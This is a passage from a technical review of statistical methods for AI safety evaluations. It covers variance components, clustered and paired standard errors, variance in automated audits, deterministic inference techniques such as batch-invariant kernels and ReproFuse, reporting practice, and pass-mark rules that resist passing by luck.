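Shared effects don't shrink as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the evaluator repeats the 400-prompt test on ten different days and finds a standard deviation of 1.33 points instead of the expected 0.87. The excess implies a day-to-day standard deviation of about one point (√(1.33² − 0.87²)). A test on a single day has a standard error of 1.8 points with 400 prompts and still about 1.0 with 40,000.

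Repeating the test many times on one day does not help, because L is still 1. This matters for hosted models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose labels changed only between days in Suzuki's tests. Two of its full outputs differed with probability 0.01 to 0.09 within a day and 0.18 to 0.52 across days.

### Why seeds are not extra data

With five answers to each of 400 prompts, the simplest way to get a correct standard error is to average the answers to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from the 400 averages. Treating all 2,000 labels as independent would give a standard error of √(0.09/2,000), or 0.67 points, about half the correct 1.28. This is too small because running five seeds on one prompt gives more information about how the model handles that prompt, but none about other prompts.

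Related prompts cause the same error. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the differences within each group of related prompts. The evaluator then squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root of the total, and divides by the number of scores. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

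Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP asks many questions about each passage of text, and its clustered standard error was 1.34, three times the 0.44 calculated without clustering. For MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.9. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1.

### Comparing two systems

If two systems answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences. Miller recommends this paired comparison because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so much of the between-prompt variance cancels.

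Suppose two versions of a model both have the components in the earlier example, and their unsafe probabilities have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts.

| Comparison on 400 prompts | Standard error of the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 answer each | 2.12 |
| Paired, 1 answer each | 1.45 |
| Paired, 5 answers each | 0.95 |

Extra answers help more here than for a single rate, because pairing removes most of B, so W makes up a larger share of what remains.

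The same quantities determine how many prompts a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula is approximately

n = 7.85 × V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on one prompt. In the example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 730 prompts with one answer from each version and about 310 with five. Under different assumptions Miller arrives at 969, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

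For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two systems differ. Suzuki applied it to Claude Haiku 4.5, whose label varied on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. If the services were equally stable, each of the four prompts would be as likely to vary on one as on the other. The probability that all four would vary on the same service would then be 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. For the cited passages, which varied on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and one through Amazon's, the probability was 0.006.

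### How many repeats

A few matching runs rule out only high rates of label changes. If each run has a probability q of departing from the usual label, all r runs will give the usual label with probability (1 − q)^r. In the earlier example of five matching runs, this probability falls to 5% when q is 45%, so the runs exclude only values of q above 45% at the one-sided 95% level.

A few runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The table's last column assumes that results follow a bell curve.

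| Runs | Highest q still plausible if all runs agree | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The split component of 3.5 in the crossed example is a very rough estimate because it came from only three splits. Ten to twenty replicates are enough to tell a large source from a small one, but ruling out a 1% chance that the label changes on one particular prompt takes 299 runs.

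An evaluator can learn more from few runs by pooling many prompts. None of Suzuki's 70 prompts changed its label in five runs, so he could put an upper limit of 4.2% on the share of prompts that would change in such a test. But his prompts came from only 49 distinct pairs of device and requirement, and if prompts from the same pair always behaved alike, the limit would be 5.9%.

### Variance in automated audits

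In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design to study SimpleAudit, their open-source tool for comparing the safety of language models. An auditor model, acting as a user, questions the target model over several turns. A judge model then grades the conversation, and the tool converts the grades to a score from 0 to 100.

They tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as targets, each in an ordinary version and an "abliterated" version with refusals disabled. They combined these targets with auditors and judges of up to four sizes, never smaller than the target, and ran every combination ten times on the same eight Norwegian scenarios.

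For each source, they report partial η², the source's sum of squares divided by the total of that sum and the residual sum of squares. The residual is the variation that no source in the analysis explains.

| Source | All six targets | Ordinary targets only | Abliterated targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

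These figures are not shares of the total variation and need not add up to one. Converting the first column to shares gives roughly 38% for the target, 14% for the auditor, 12% for the judge and 36% for the residual, which is the unexplained variation. The conversion is approximate because the design leaves out some combinations.

Part of the residual is probably interaction, which the analysis does not include. Gautam and colleagues found that stronger auditors lowered the scores of ordinary models, and that the differences between those models nearly disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-5 was the auditor. They expect much of the judge's effect, but not the auditor's, to cancel when a team compares two targets, because a strict judge lowers both scores. The analysis also has no component for scenarios. The researchers kept the eight scenarios fixed because estimating their effect would have taken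 many more runs.

A score can have a large target component without measuring safety. Gautam and colleagues ran the same analysis on Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which grades conversations on 38 scales. On its scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour, partial η² was about 0.5 for the target and below 0.03 for both the auditor and the judge. Yet for two of the three model sizes, the scale separated ordinary from abliterated models no better than chance, so it was apparently measuring some other difference between the models.

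They also examined how quickly the scores converge as runs are added. For ordinary targets, the average gap between a scenario's score from k runs and its score from all ten fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. This drop makes the scores look more stable than they are, because the nine runs are part of the ten. If σ is the standard deviation of one run, the gap has a standard deviation of σ√(1/k − 1/10), which shrinks by a factor of nine between k = 1 and k = 9, however noisy the runs are. The reported figures shrink by almost exactly that factor, as do those for Petri's main safety scale.

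The single-run gap of 8.3 points is more informative. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a ten-run average for one scenario has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Averaging over scenarios reduces this error. A larger test ran 36 scenarios ten times. The 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis, one of the models being compared for Norwegian public services, scored 43.7, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points over the ten runs. Google's Gemma 3 of the same size scored 37.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The six-point difference therefore has a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten runs are enough to show that Borealis is ahead on these scenarios, but they can't show whether it would stay ahead on 36 others.

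### Separating the model's noise from the judge's

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) studied ways to adjust a safety instruction so that a model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For each request, they collected five answers from Gemma 3 1B at temperature 0.7, and a judge model labelled every answer five times at temperature 0.

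All five labels agreed for 99.79% of the answers, so nearly all the variation between reruns came from the tested model. The judge also affected the results by returning no usable label for 2.7% of the answers, which the researchers excluded. They argue that these failures do not depend on the request and so cause no bias. But the failure rate was below 1% for some methods of adjusting the instruction and about 3% for others, so the failures may depend on the answers. A 3% exclusion rate is as large as some of the reported improvements, including a 2.8-point fall in the attack success rate.

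Ten runs with the original instruction gave an average attack success rate of 13.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points and a 95% interval of 12.4% to 15.3%. Dherin and colleagues state that their intervals cover variation in the model's answers but not the choice of prompts.

The variance formula estimates the missing part. A standard deviation of 2.03 points with 100 prompts implies a W of 0.041. The total variance of one label is 0.138 × 0.862 = 0.119, which leaves 0.078 for B. The full standard error is √(0.078/100 + 0.041/1,000), or 2.9 points, more than four times the 0.64 points from reruns alone. An interval for new prompts of the same kind would run from about 8% to 19%.

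Their own data support this estimate. When they randomly divided their pool of 300 prompt pairs into three equal sets, the attack success rates differed by up to 5.2 points. With B at 0.078, the difference between two such sets would have a standard deviation of 4.0 points. They then rearranged the sets to have similar difficulty, which makes the sets more alike but not more representative of the requests people might write.

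### Simple standard errors or a hierarchical model

Simple standard errors need few assumptions, and anyone can recalculate them from a table of scores. With several hundred independent prompts, they are usually enough for a single rate or a paired comparison. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

Miller's formulas work badly with small samples and extreme rates. If none of 20 answers is unsafe, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a true unsafe rate as high as 14% is still plausible. They also don't cover several crossed sources of variation, such as three judges, five training seeds and ten attack families in one test.

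A hierarchical model handles such cases by estimating all the components together. It treats each prompt, attack family, judge or run as a draw from a wider population, and uses the whole dataset to improve the estimate for each group. Suppose the overall unsafe rate is 10%, the true rates of attack families have a standard deviation of 5 points, and three of ten answers in one family are unsafe. The family's observed rate has a variance of about 0.09/10 = 0.009, compared with 0.05² = 0.0025 between families. The model gives the observed rate a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.009) = 0.22 and estimates the family's true rate at 10% + 0.22 × 20%, or about 14%. With 60 unsafe answers out of 200, the weight would be 0.85 and the estimate 27%.

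This protects a team from overreacting to three bad answers, but it can also hide an unusually dangerous family that has only a few prompts. The model assumes that the families resemble one another, and a new kind of attack may not resemble the others. With only three judges or splits, the estimated component may also depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions about its size.

A simple or clustered standard error based on prompt averages is the better default for a headline rate. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when several sources vary at once or a test has many small categories. The raw counts for each category should accompany the model's estimates, so that readers can see where it has pulled an alarming result towards the average.

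## Removing the variation that can be removed

A team that knows which stages of its pipeline vary can make most of them repeatable. The table lists the main measures, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. These measures make reruns give the same results, but they do not make a small set of prompts more representative.

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
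| Save each prompt's identifier and set | splits that change between runs | dependence on that one split | a small file |
| Store embeddings and answers under a hash | differences from recomputing | no proof that the pipeline still gives the same result | disk space |
| Use separate seeds | one random choice disturbing another | rounding | a little code |
| Pin software and model versions | unnoticed updates | batching and hardware | upkeep |
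| Turn on deterministic framework settings | random thread order in many operations | changing batches | some slower operations |
| Use exact search | effects of how an index was built | changes in the vectors | time that grows with the collection |
| Compute in FP32 | most swapped tokens | rare near-ties | about twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| Use batch-invariant kernels | effects of other requests | GPU model and some server settings | 18% more time in one 2026 test |
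| Fix the GPU model | differences between GPU models | the eventual loss of that hardware | less choice of machines |

### Saved results and separate seeds

Saving the split, as described earlier, takes very few resources, and the team can save embeddings and answers too. The software hashes each input together with a manifest, a file that lists the configuration, and stores the result under that hash. It reuses the stored result when the same input appears again with the same manifest. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changes the manifest and therefore the hash, so the software computes a new embedding instead of returning the old one. For the 5,000 prompts in the running example, embeddings of 384 FP32 numbers take up less than 8 megabytes.

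The manifest has to be complete. Suzuki's manifests list models, libraries and parameters but not the pipeline's own source code, so a team that copied this design could fix a bug and still get stored results from before the fix. For sampled answers, the hash also has to include each draw's number, or a request for 50 answers will return 50 copies of one. The team also has to bypass the store when it measures variation, because otherwise repeated runs will return the same stored result.

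Separate seeds for the data split, training and sampling keep the random draws in one step from affecting those in another. If all three share one generator, an extra draw during the split changes every later draw. The team can derive each seed from a hash of a master seed, the purpose and the prompt's identifier. A prompt then gets the same seed for a given purpose, whatever order the software processes prompts in.

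*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robots by injecting faults such as delayed arm commands. It used separate seeds for the robot's controller, the choice of fault and the generation of test cases. The seeds were assigned before testing, and each test kept its own whichever GPU ran it. Separate seeds also let a team vary one source of variation at a time, as the crossed designs in the previous section require.

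### Versions, settings and search

Pinning means installing a specific version of every library, driver and model file instead of the latest one. A container image, which packages a program with the software it needs, keeps most of these versions together.

Text that software adds to a prompt also needs to be held constant. Llama 3.2's chat template, which wraps each user message in the format the model expects, inserts the current date. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that when a test ran past midnight, the new date alone could make outputs differ on up to 37.6% of problems in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of hardware.

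PyTorch and similar frameworks have a setting that avoids operations whose threads run in random order. It is most useful in training, where such operations are common. Yuan and colleagues warn that results can still vary with the setting on. The setting also does not stop a server from changing the batch.

Framework settings also may not reach every kernel. Cooper and colleagues turned off TF32 in PyTorch, then ran nine matrix multiplications in Triton, a separate language for writing GPU kernels. All nine still used TF32 unless the kernel itself specified full precision. Autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, is another setting to turn off, because different versions can add numbers in a different order. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the same autotuning search on one A100, the chosen version changed for one of nine matrix shapes because two versions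 were almost equally fast.

With exact search, results do not depend on how an index was built. For a few thousand vectors, exact search is fast enough that an approximate index saves little time. Sorting passages with equal scores by identifier keeps their order fixed.

### Higher precision and LayerCast

Computing in FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They designed LayerCast to save some of the memory. It stores weights in BF16 for the linear layers, which do most of a model's matrix multiplication. Just before each of these layers runs, LayerCast makes a temporary FP32 copy of its weights and multiplies in FP32. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% for full FP32.

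LayerCast saves memory but not much time. When a model generates text, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights, and under LayerCast it still has to read the FP32 copies.

Higher precision also makes swapped tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1 and about 0.01% were below 0.001, so the share of tokens at risk of being swapped shrinks in proportion to the numerical error. Switching GPU models typically changed the gap by 0.063 in BF16 and by about 0.00002 to 0.00004 under LayerCast.

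By a rough calculation, a shift of 0.063 could change about 0.63% of tokens. Half of all shifts go in the harmless direction, so about 0.32% of tokens do change, which gives a 1,000-token answer a 96% chance of diverging. With a shift of 0.00002, the chance is about 0.1%, so a few answers would still diverge in a test with thousands of long ones.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition the same however many requests share the batch. For RMSNorm, the kernel always processes each vector on a single core, even if other cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, it uses the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines measured its matrix multiplication as about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

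Attention needs two changes. First, the server writes new tokens into the KV cache before the attention kernel runs, so that old and new tokens are always in one continuous layout. Second, the kernel splits the text into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces. With 256-token pieces, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

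Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with answers of about 100 tokens. The ordinary server took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. The company had put little effort into speed. Suzuki later tested the batch-invariant mode built into vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, with eight simultaneous senders, and it added only 18% to the running time. His prompts were far longer and his model larger, so the two results are not directly comparable and don't show how much the method has improved.

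The mode was still in beta and did not work with every model. Suzuki, for example, could not run Qwen3.8-27B in it. A team should check that the mode supports a model before choosing it for a pipeline that has to be repeatable.

### Verified replay with LLM-42

LLM-42, also from 2026, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the server generates tokens in the ordinary way, then periodically recomputes them in a deterministic, fixed-shape pass. If the tokens differ, the server goes back to where they diverged and continues from there.

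Suppose the server has generated 32 tokens and the check gives a different token at position 20. The server keeps the first 19, takes the checked token as the 20th and discards the other 12. The user receives only checked tokens, so the text is the same every time. Checking should take less time than generating, since the model can process a block of existing tokens together, but every mismatch wastes the work of generating the discarded tokens.

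A server can apply LLM-42's check to only the requests that need it, so an evaluator could ask for repeatable answers while other customers on the same machine get ordinary speed. LLM-42 does not make results agree between different GPU models.

### Identical results on different GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not remove differences between GPU models, because each generation of NVIDIA's tensor cores (the units that do most matrix multiplication) rounds in its own undocumented way. The simplest remedy is to run everything on one GPU model and record which one. Cooper and colleagues propose an alternative called ReproFuse, which aims to produce identical results on several GPU models.

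ReproFuse avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a published standard and round identically on every GPU model. It splits each sum according to the size of the matrices alone and always adds the subtotals in the same order. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but it converts the weights inside the arithmetic units' registers, so the GPU reads half as much data from memory.

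The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The table gives the range across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Problems with different output on different GPU models | Pairs of reruns that differed on one GPU model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31–100% | 0–25% |
| LayerCast | 0–0.51% | 0% |
| ReproFuse | 0–0.08% | 0% |

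The highest LayerCast figure is equivalent to one problem out of 198. ReproFuse also failed on only one problem, and the researchers traced that failure to the attention kernel on the H100. ReproFuse fixes only the linear layers and leaves attention to the server's usual kernels, so it does not guarantee identical text.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but neither gets the speed of tensor cores. In the researchers' tests, ReproFuse's multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as TF32 ones during generation and 5.6 times as long while reading a prompt. The tests used one GPU at a time and batches of 32. A request's result stays the same in batches of up to 64 but can change at 65, where ReproFuse switches to another kernel configuration.

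### A whole pipeline made repeatable

Suzuki's second experiment combined most of these measures in one system. His pipeline read 337 public documents about blood glucose meters (3,150 pages, 100 of which were scans that needed text recognition). It cut the text into chunks of up to 1,400 characters, embedded them one at a time, and used exact search to find the six chunks most relevant to each requirement. Gemma 4 31B then judged 776 device-requirement pairs with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels. A fixed rule removed any quotation that did not appear in the source.

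He ran the pipeline once as a reference, then repeated it with the interruptions, reorderings and changes of load described earlier. He also restarted the model server and moved to another machine with the same GPU model. Every hash at every stage matched the reference. Of the 776 written explanations, 746 were distinct, so the pipeline was not repeating one stock answer. Four runs on 85 documents about infusion pumps also matched one another.

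The results changed when he altered the configuration. The table shows how many items still matched the reference run.

| Change | Documents with the same text | Documents with the same embeddings | Same full output, of 776 | Same label, of 776 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a harmless one | 337 | 337 | 776 | 776 |
| H100 instead of RTX PRO 6000 | 327 | 0 | 117 | 742 |
| Smaller prefill limit, one item at a time | – | – | 776 | 776 |
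| Smaller prefill limit, 8 at a time (two runs) | – | – | 662 and 654 | 770 and 768 |
| Smaller prefill limit, 16 at a time | – | – | 609 | 768 |

A second H100 machine gave the same results as the first, so the 34 changed labels came from the change in GPU type. An A100 could not run the configuration.

Lowering the prefill limit from 16,600 tokens per step to 4,096 changed the outputs. Lowering it to 16,384 changed nothing. The limit therefore belongs in the recorded configuration, even though it appears to affect only speed.

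The evidence comes from a single preprint by Suzuki, who works for the firm that sells the software and is named as inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the firm has replicated the result. Suzuki plans to publish the hashes and a minimal version of the code, which would let others check it. He describes the pipeline's repeatability as an empirical finding, not a proof, so an operation he did not test could still break it.

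### Identical bytes or equivalent behaviour

Comparing hashes of the outputs needs no judgement, but any change in the bytes fails the test. A detector score that moves from 0.8312 to 0.8313 fails even if the threshold is 0.5. A team can instead state in advance what has to stay the same, such as the set of flagged prompts.

Tian and colleagues used a criterion of this kind. They replayed 1,600 simulated robot tests with the same specification and seeds, and required only the safety-relevant behaviour to match, not every position of the robot's arm. All 1,600 replays matched. If the tests were independent, the true mismatch rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2%.

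They also replayed eight selected cases ten times each with a new seed for the robot's controller, and all 80 replays matched. This is weaker evidence than 80 separate cases would give. If all replays of one case behaved alike, eight matching cases would rule out only mismatch rates above about 31%. The result also depends on how broad the matching criterion is. If it compared only whether the robot moved, almost every replay would match.

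A tolerance can let small changes add up when each run is compared with the previous one. If the team accepts differences of up to 0.01, a score can go from 0.500 to 0.509 and then to 0.518 without failing either comparison. Comparing every run with one fixed reference prevents this.

Byte equality suits stored embeddings and audit records, where any difference needs an explanation. A behavioural criterion is more useful for checking whether a detector's decisions stay the same when a team moves it to new hardware. Suzuki's change of GPU would have failed both tests, because 4.4% of the labels changed.

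### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines argue that developers should treat unexplained numerical differences as bugs and fix them. Suzuki adds practical reasons for doing so. An auditor can regenerate a stored judgement and see exactly what led to it. After a change to a model or document, every difference in the output is due to that change, so the team can list the affected items. The team also needs to rerun the model only on inputs that have changed.

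Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and they argue that a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of it. They claim that deterministic safety tests underestimate risk because rare dangerous answers appear only when an evaluator samples many times and rewords the prompts. They also point out that an attack prompt that works once on a deterministic system keeps working.

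They propose two other goals. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different answers stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. Semantic stability means the meaning or the safety outcome stays the same even if the words change. They accept that identical outputs are still extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

Their strongest argument, that testing with one greedy answer is inadequate, is correct. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 2% of the time when sampled, greedy decoding will probably give a safe answer on every run. Ordinary rounding noise would not reveal the unsafe answer either, because it only swaps tokens that are almost tied. If the unsafe answer begins with a token that has a 2% probability and the refusal begins with one that has 98%, the unsafe answer would stay hidden however often the batch changed.

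Inference can be deterministic without greedy decoding. With batch-invariant kernels and a recorded seed, a server can sample at temperature 1 and still return the same answer whenever someone reuses that seed. An evaluator can draw 50 answers with 50 different seeds. For the 2% prompt, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 64%, as calculated earlier. If seed 37 produces one, a developer can regenerate that answer to study how it arose.

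Repeating the same 50 seeds adds no information about the rate, so a more precise estimate requires new seeds. After retraining the model, the developer should also test many seeds, not just seed 37, because the new model may produce a different answer from the same random numbers even if it is just as unsafe overall.

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether repeatability is worth the extra time. If deterministic inference takes 18% longer, an evaluator can generate only 42 repeatable answers in the time it takes to generate 50 ordinary ones. An evaluator who wants only an average unsafe rate may do better with the extra answers, and Suzuki agrees that statistical consistency is enough for questions about a whole population. Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars where the budget allows, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Byte-level repeatability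 is worth the extra time when someone has to defend or investigate an individual answer, or find out exactly what an update changed.

A model that passes a test with deterministic kernels may later run on a server without them, where rounding differences can change some answers. The evaluator should repeat part of the test on the deployed configuration to see how often answers change.

### What customers of a hosted model can do

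Customers of a hosted model cannot choose its kernels, batch sizes or type of GPU, and usually cannot choose its number format. They can request a specific model version where the provider offers one, and set the temperature and seed where the service accepts them. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI introduced a field called system_fingerprint to help customers track changes to its servers. Customers should store any such field with each answer, along with the time, the settings and the version name in the response. They should also record which service they used to reach the model, since the same model can behave differently through different services.

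Shortening prompts does not reliably remove the variation. Suzuki sent each of the 14 hosted deployments 49 much shorter prompts, each containing only the six retrieved passages. The output of nine deployments still varied on 48 or 49 of them. Only three deployments returned identical text every time within a day: two Gemini models through Google's developer service, and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon's.

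Customers can still make the rest of the pipeline repeatable. They can collect the hosted model's answers once, store them, and label them with a judge model on their own server. They can also run a small embedding model locally instead of calling a hosted one. Rerunning the analysis on the stored answers then gives the same result, although collecting new answers may change it.

A customer can detect unannounced changes by sending the same prompts several times a day and comparing the variation between days with the variation within a day. This can reveal a shift in the overall pattern, but not whether an update caused a particular answer to change. Providers also retire old versions, often with only months of notice. After that, the stored answers are the only evidence of how the model behaved. Teams eventually replace their own hardware too, and Suzuki recommends archiving the weights,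 drivers and container images with the records, then listing which results change on the new machine.

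## Reporting a result and deciding whether a system passes

Reports on safety detectors often include a sentence such as "Results may vary slightly because embedding generation and data splits are non-deterministic." Readers cannot tell from this how much the results vary, which source contributes more to the variation, how many runs the team compared, or whether another run could change the conclusion.

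The sentence also combines two very different sources of variation. In the running example, recomputing the embeddings would rarely change a decision. A new split can change the detector, the threshold and the test prompts, but the split stays the same unless the team redraws it.

With invented figures in line with the earlier calculations, the team could write this instead:

> The detector caught 180 of 200 harmful test prompts, a recall of 90%. The 95% interval is 85% to 94% and accounts only for the choice of harmful test prompts. Recomputing the embeddings 20 times, with the split, weights and threshold fixed, changed the decision on one harmful prompt, so recall was either 90.0% or 90.5%. Across 50 new splits, each with a new detector and threshold, recall had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and a minimum of 83%, above the required 80%.

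"Slightly" fairly describes half a point but not three points. The conclusion holds here because the requirement is well below the average. If the requirement had been 90%, about half the splits would have failed.

### What to report

| Item | What to record | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | weights, software and driver versions, number format, GPU model, batch and prefill settings, prompt templates; for a hosted model, the service, version name and dates | repeat the test, or explain a different result |
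| Split | a file with each prompt's identifier, group and set | check for related prompts in different sets |
| Seeds | the numbers, what each one controls, and how the team chose them | rule out a lucky pick |
| Replicates | how many times the team repeated each stage | judge how well the team measured the variation |
| Interval | the method and the sources it covers | tell rerun noise from uncertainty about new prompts |
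| Threshold | its value, the target rate, and the calibration prompts | tell whether the team chose it on the test data |
| Runs | every run, including failed, exploratory and discarded ones | tell whether the result is typical |

Larsen covers much of this list in his study of refusals. He gives the versions of his server program, PyTorch and CUDA, the GPU model, the batch size, all five seeds, and the judges' instructions and temperatures. He also says he left the determinism settings at their defaults. In a footnote, he discloses a trial of another judge model and a fifth model whose answers he generated but did not put through the main judge. Readers could not otherwise have known about those runs. His configuration table does not give the exact revision of each model's weights, which someone repeating the work would also need.

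Larsen also shows how much one of his headline figures depends on an arbitrary cut-off. With his cut-off of 80% agreement, 10.4% of prompts count as unstable for Llama 3.1 8B. The figure would be 6.2% with a 70% cut-off and 17.6% with a 90% cut-off. A team that picked its cut-off after seeing these numbers could make the model look more or less stable.

Failed calls also need a rule. In Suzuki's tests of hosted models, 78 calls failed when his account ran out of credit, and he sent them again. Another 39 reached the output limit without returning a usable assessment, and he counted those as different from every other run. It is sensible to treat the two groups differently. Resending the first group introduces no bias, because running out of credit is unrelated to what the model would have answered. Reaching the output limit does depend on the answer, so dropping those calls could hide a problem.

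An evaluator can calculate the possible effect of missing labels by counting them all as safe, then all as unsafe. Suppose a judge returns no label for 12 of 400 answers and calls 40 of the other 388 unsafe. The reported unsafe rate is 10.3%, but it would be 10.0% if all 12 were safe and 13.0% if all 12 were unsafe. If the limit is 12%, the evaluator has to read those 12 answers before announcing a pass.

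An interval is hard to interpret unless the report says whether it covers reruns or new prompts. In the earlier example, with an unsafe rate of 10% on 400 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±1.7 points for reruns and ±2.9 points for new prompts. The report should give both or say which one it gives.

### Repeated attempts at a pass mark

Suppose a model passes a safety test if at most 10% of its answers to 400 harmful prompts are unsafe. If its true unsafe rate is exactly 10%, the measured rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it, so the model passes about half the time. If the developer runs three independent tests and reports the best one, the model fails only if it fails all three, so its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

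That figure assumes new prompts for each test. Three runs on the same 400 prompts share any luck in the choice of prompts, so they tend to pass or fail together. With the variance components from the earlier example (0.06 between prompts and 0.03 within them), the correlation between two runs is ρ = 0.06/0.09, or 2/3. If the results follow a joint bell curve, the chance that at least one of three runs is on the passing side is

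1 − (1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π)),

which comes to 70%. For a fully deterministic model the correlation is 1, and extra runs add nothing to the original 50%. The 88% does apply to reruns if the limit concerns only these 400 prompts and the model's true rate on them is exactly 10%, because the choice of prompts is then no longer a source of luck.

Developers can rerun tests selectively without being dishonest. A developer who sees a failure may look for a technical cause, find a misconfigured server, fix it and run the test again. After a pass, the developer has little reason to look. The developer therefore discards failures from misconfigured servers but keeps passes from them, even though each decision was reasonable.

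### Rules that are harder to pass by luck

The simplest protection is a written rule, fixed before the first run. It should specify the number of runs, the prompts, how to combine the results, and which technical faults justify starting again. The team then has to check for those faults after every run, whether or not the model passed.

Averaging all the runs works better than picking one. A model with a true rate of 12% meets the 10% limit on about 12% of single runs, and on 33% of attempts if the developer can take the best of three. If the developer averages three runs on separate sets of 400 prompts, the model passes only about 2% of the time. A model exactly at the limit still passes about half the time, even with averaging.

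The pass mark has to be below the limit to fail such a model reliably. The standard error at a 10% unsafe rate is 1.5 points, so a margin of 1.645 standard errors is about 2.5 points. That puts the pass mark at 7.5%, or 30 unsafe answers out of 400. The exact binomial calculation is slightly stricter and lowers the maximum to 29. This is the same as requiring the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the unsafe rate to be below 10%.

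The table gives the chance of passing under each rule, with one answer per prompt and new prompts for every run.

| True unsafe rate | One run, at most 40 unsafe | Best of three runs, at most 40 unsafe | One run, at most 29 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | over 99% | over 99% | 87% |
| 8% | 94% | over 99% | 33% |
| 10% | 54% | 90% | 4% |
| 12% | 12% | 33% | under 1% |

The figures for a true rate of 10% are a little above 50% and 88% because exactly 40 unsafe answers counts as a pass.

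The stricter rule often fails models that are within the limit. A model with a true rate of 8%, for example, fails two times out of three. The developer can fix this by using a larger test. With about 1,800 prompts, that model would have a 90% chance of passing, while a model at the limit would have a chance below 5%. The margin also has to cover every source of variation that matters. Including the one-point shift between days from the earlier example increases the margin to about 3 points.

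A developer can have up to three attempts if each has a stricter pass mark. Dividing the accepted 5% chance of error by three gives 1.7% per attempt, which lowers the maximum number of unsafe answers from 29 to 27. The overall chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit then stays below 5%, even if the attempts share prompts. But if the developer retrains the model between attempts to fix the failures found, the old prompts have become development data and the next test needs new ones.

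Some rules instead fail a model only if its rate of unsafe answers is significantly above the limit. With 400 prompts, a model would fail only if it gave at least 51 unsafe answers, and one with a true rate of 12% would pass about two times out of three. It would pass even more often with fewer prompts, so passing under such a rule is poor evidence of safety.

The rule also has to specify which rate it limits, because two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, as they did in BARC-Bench.

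### When a test finds no failures

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 trials, the limit is 0.0099, or about 1%. The limit is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

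| Failures | Independent trials | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

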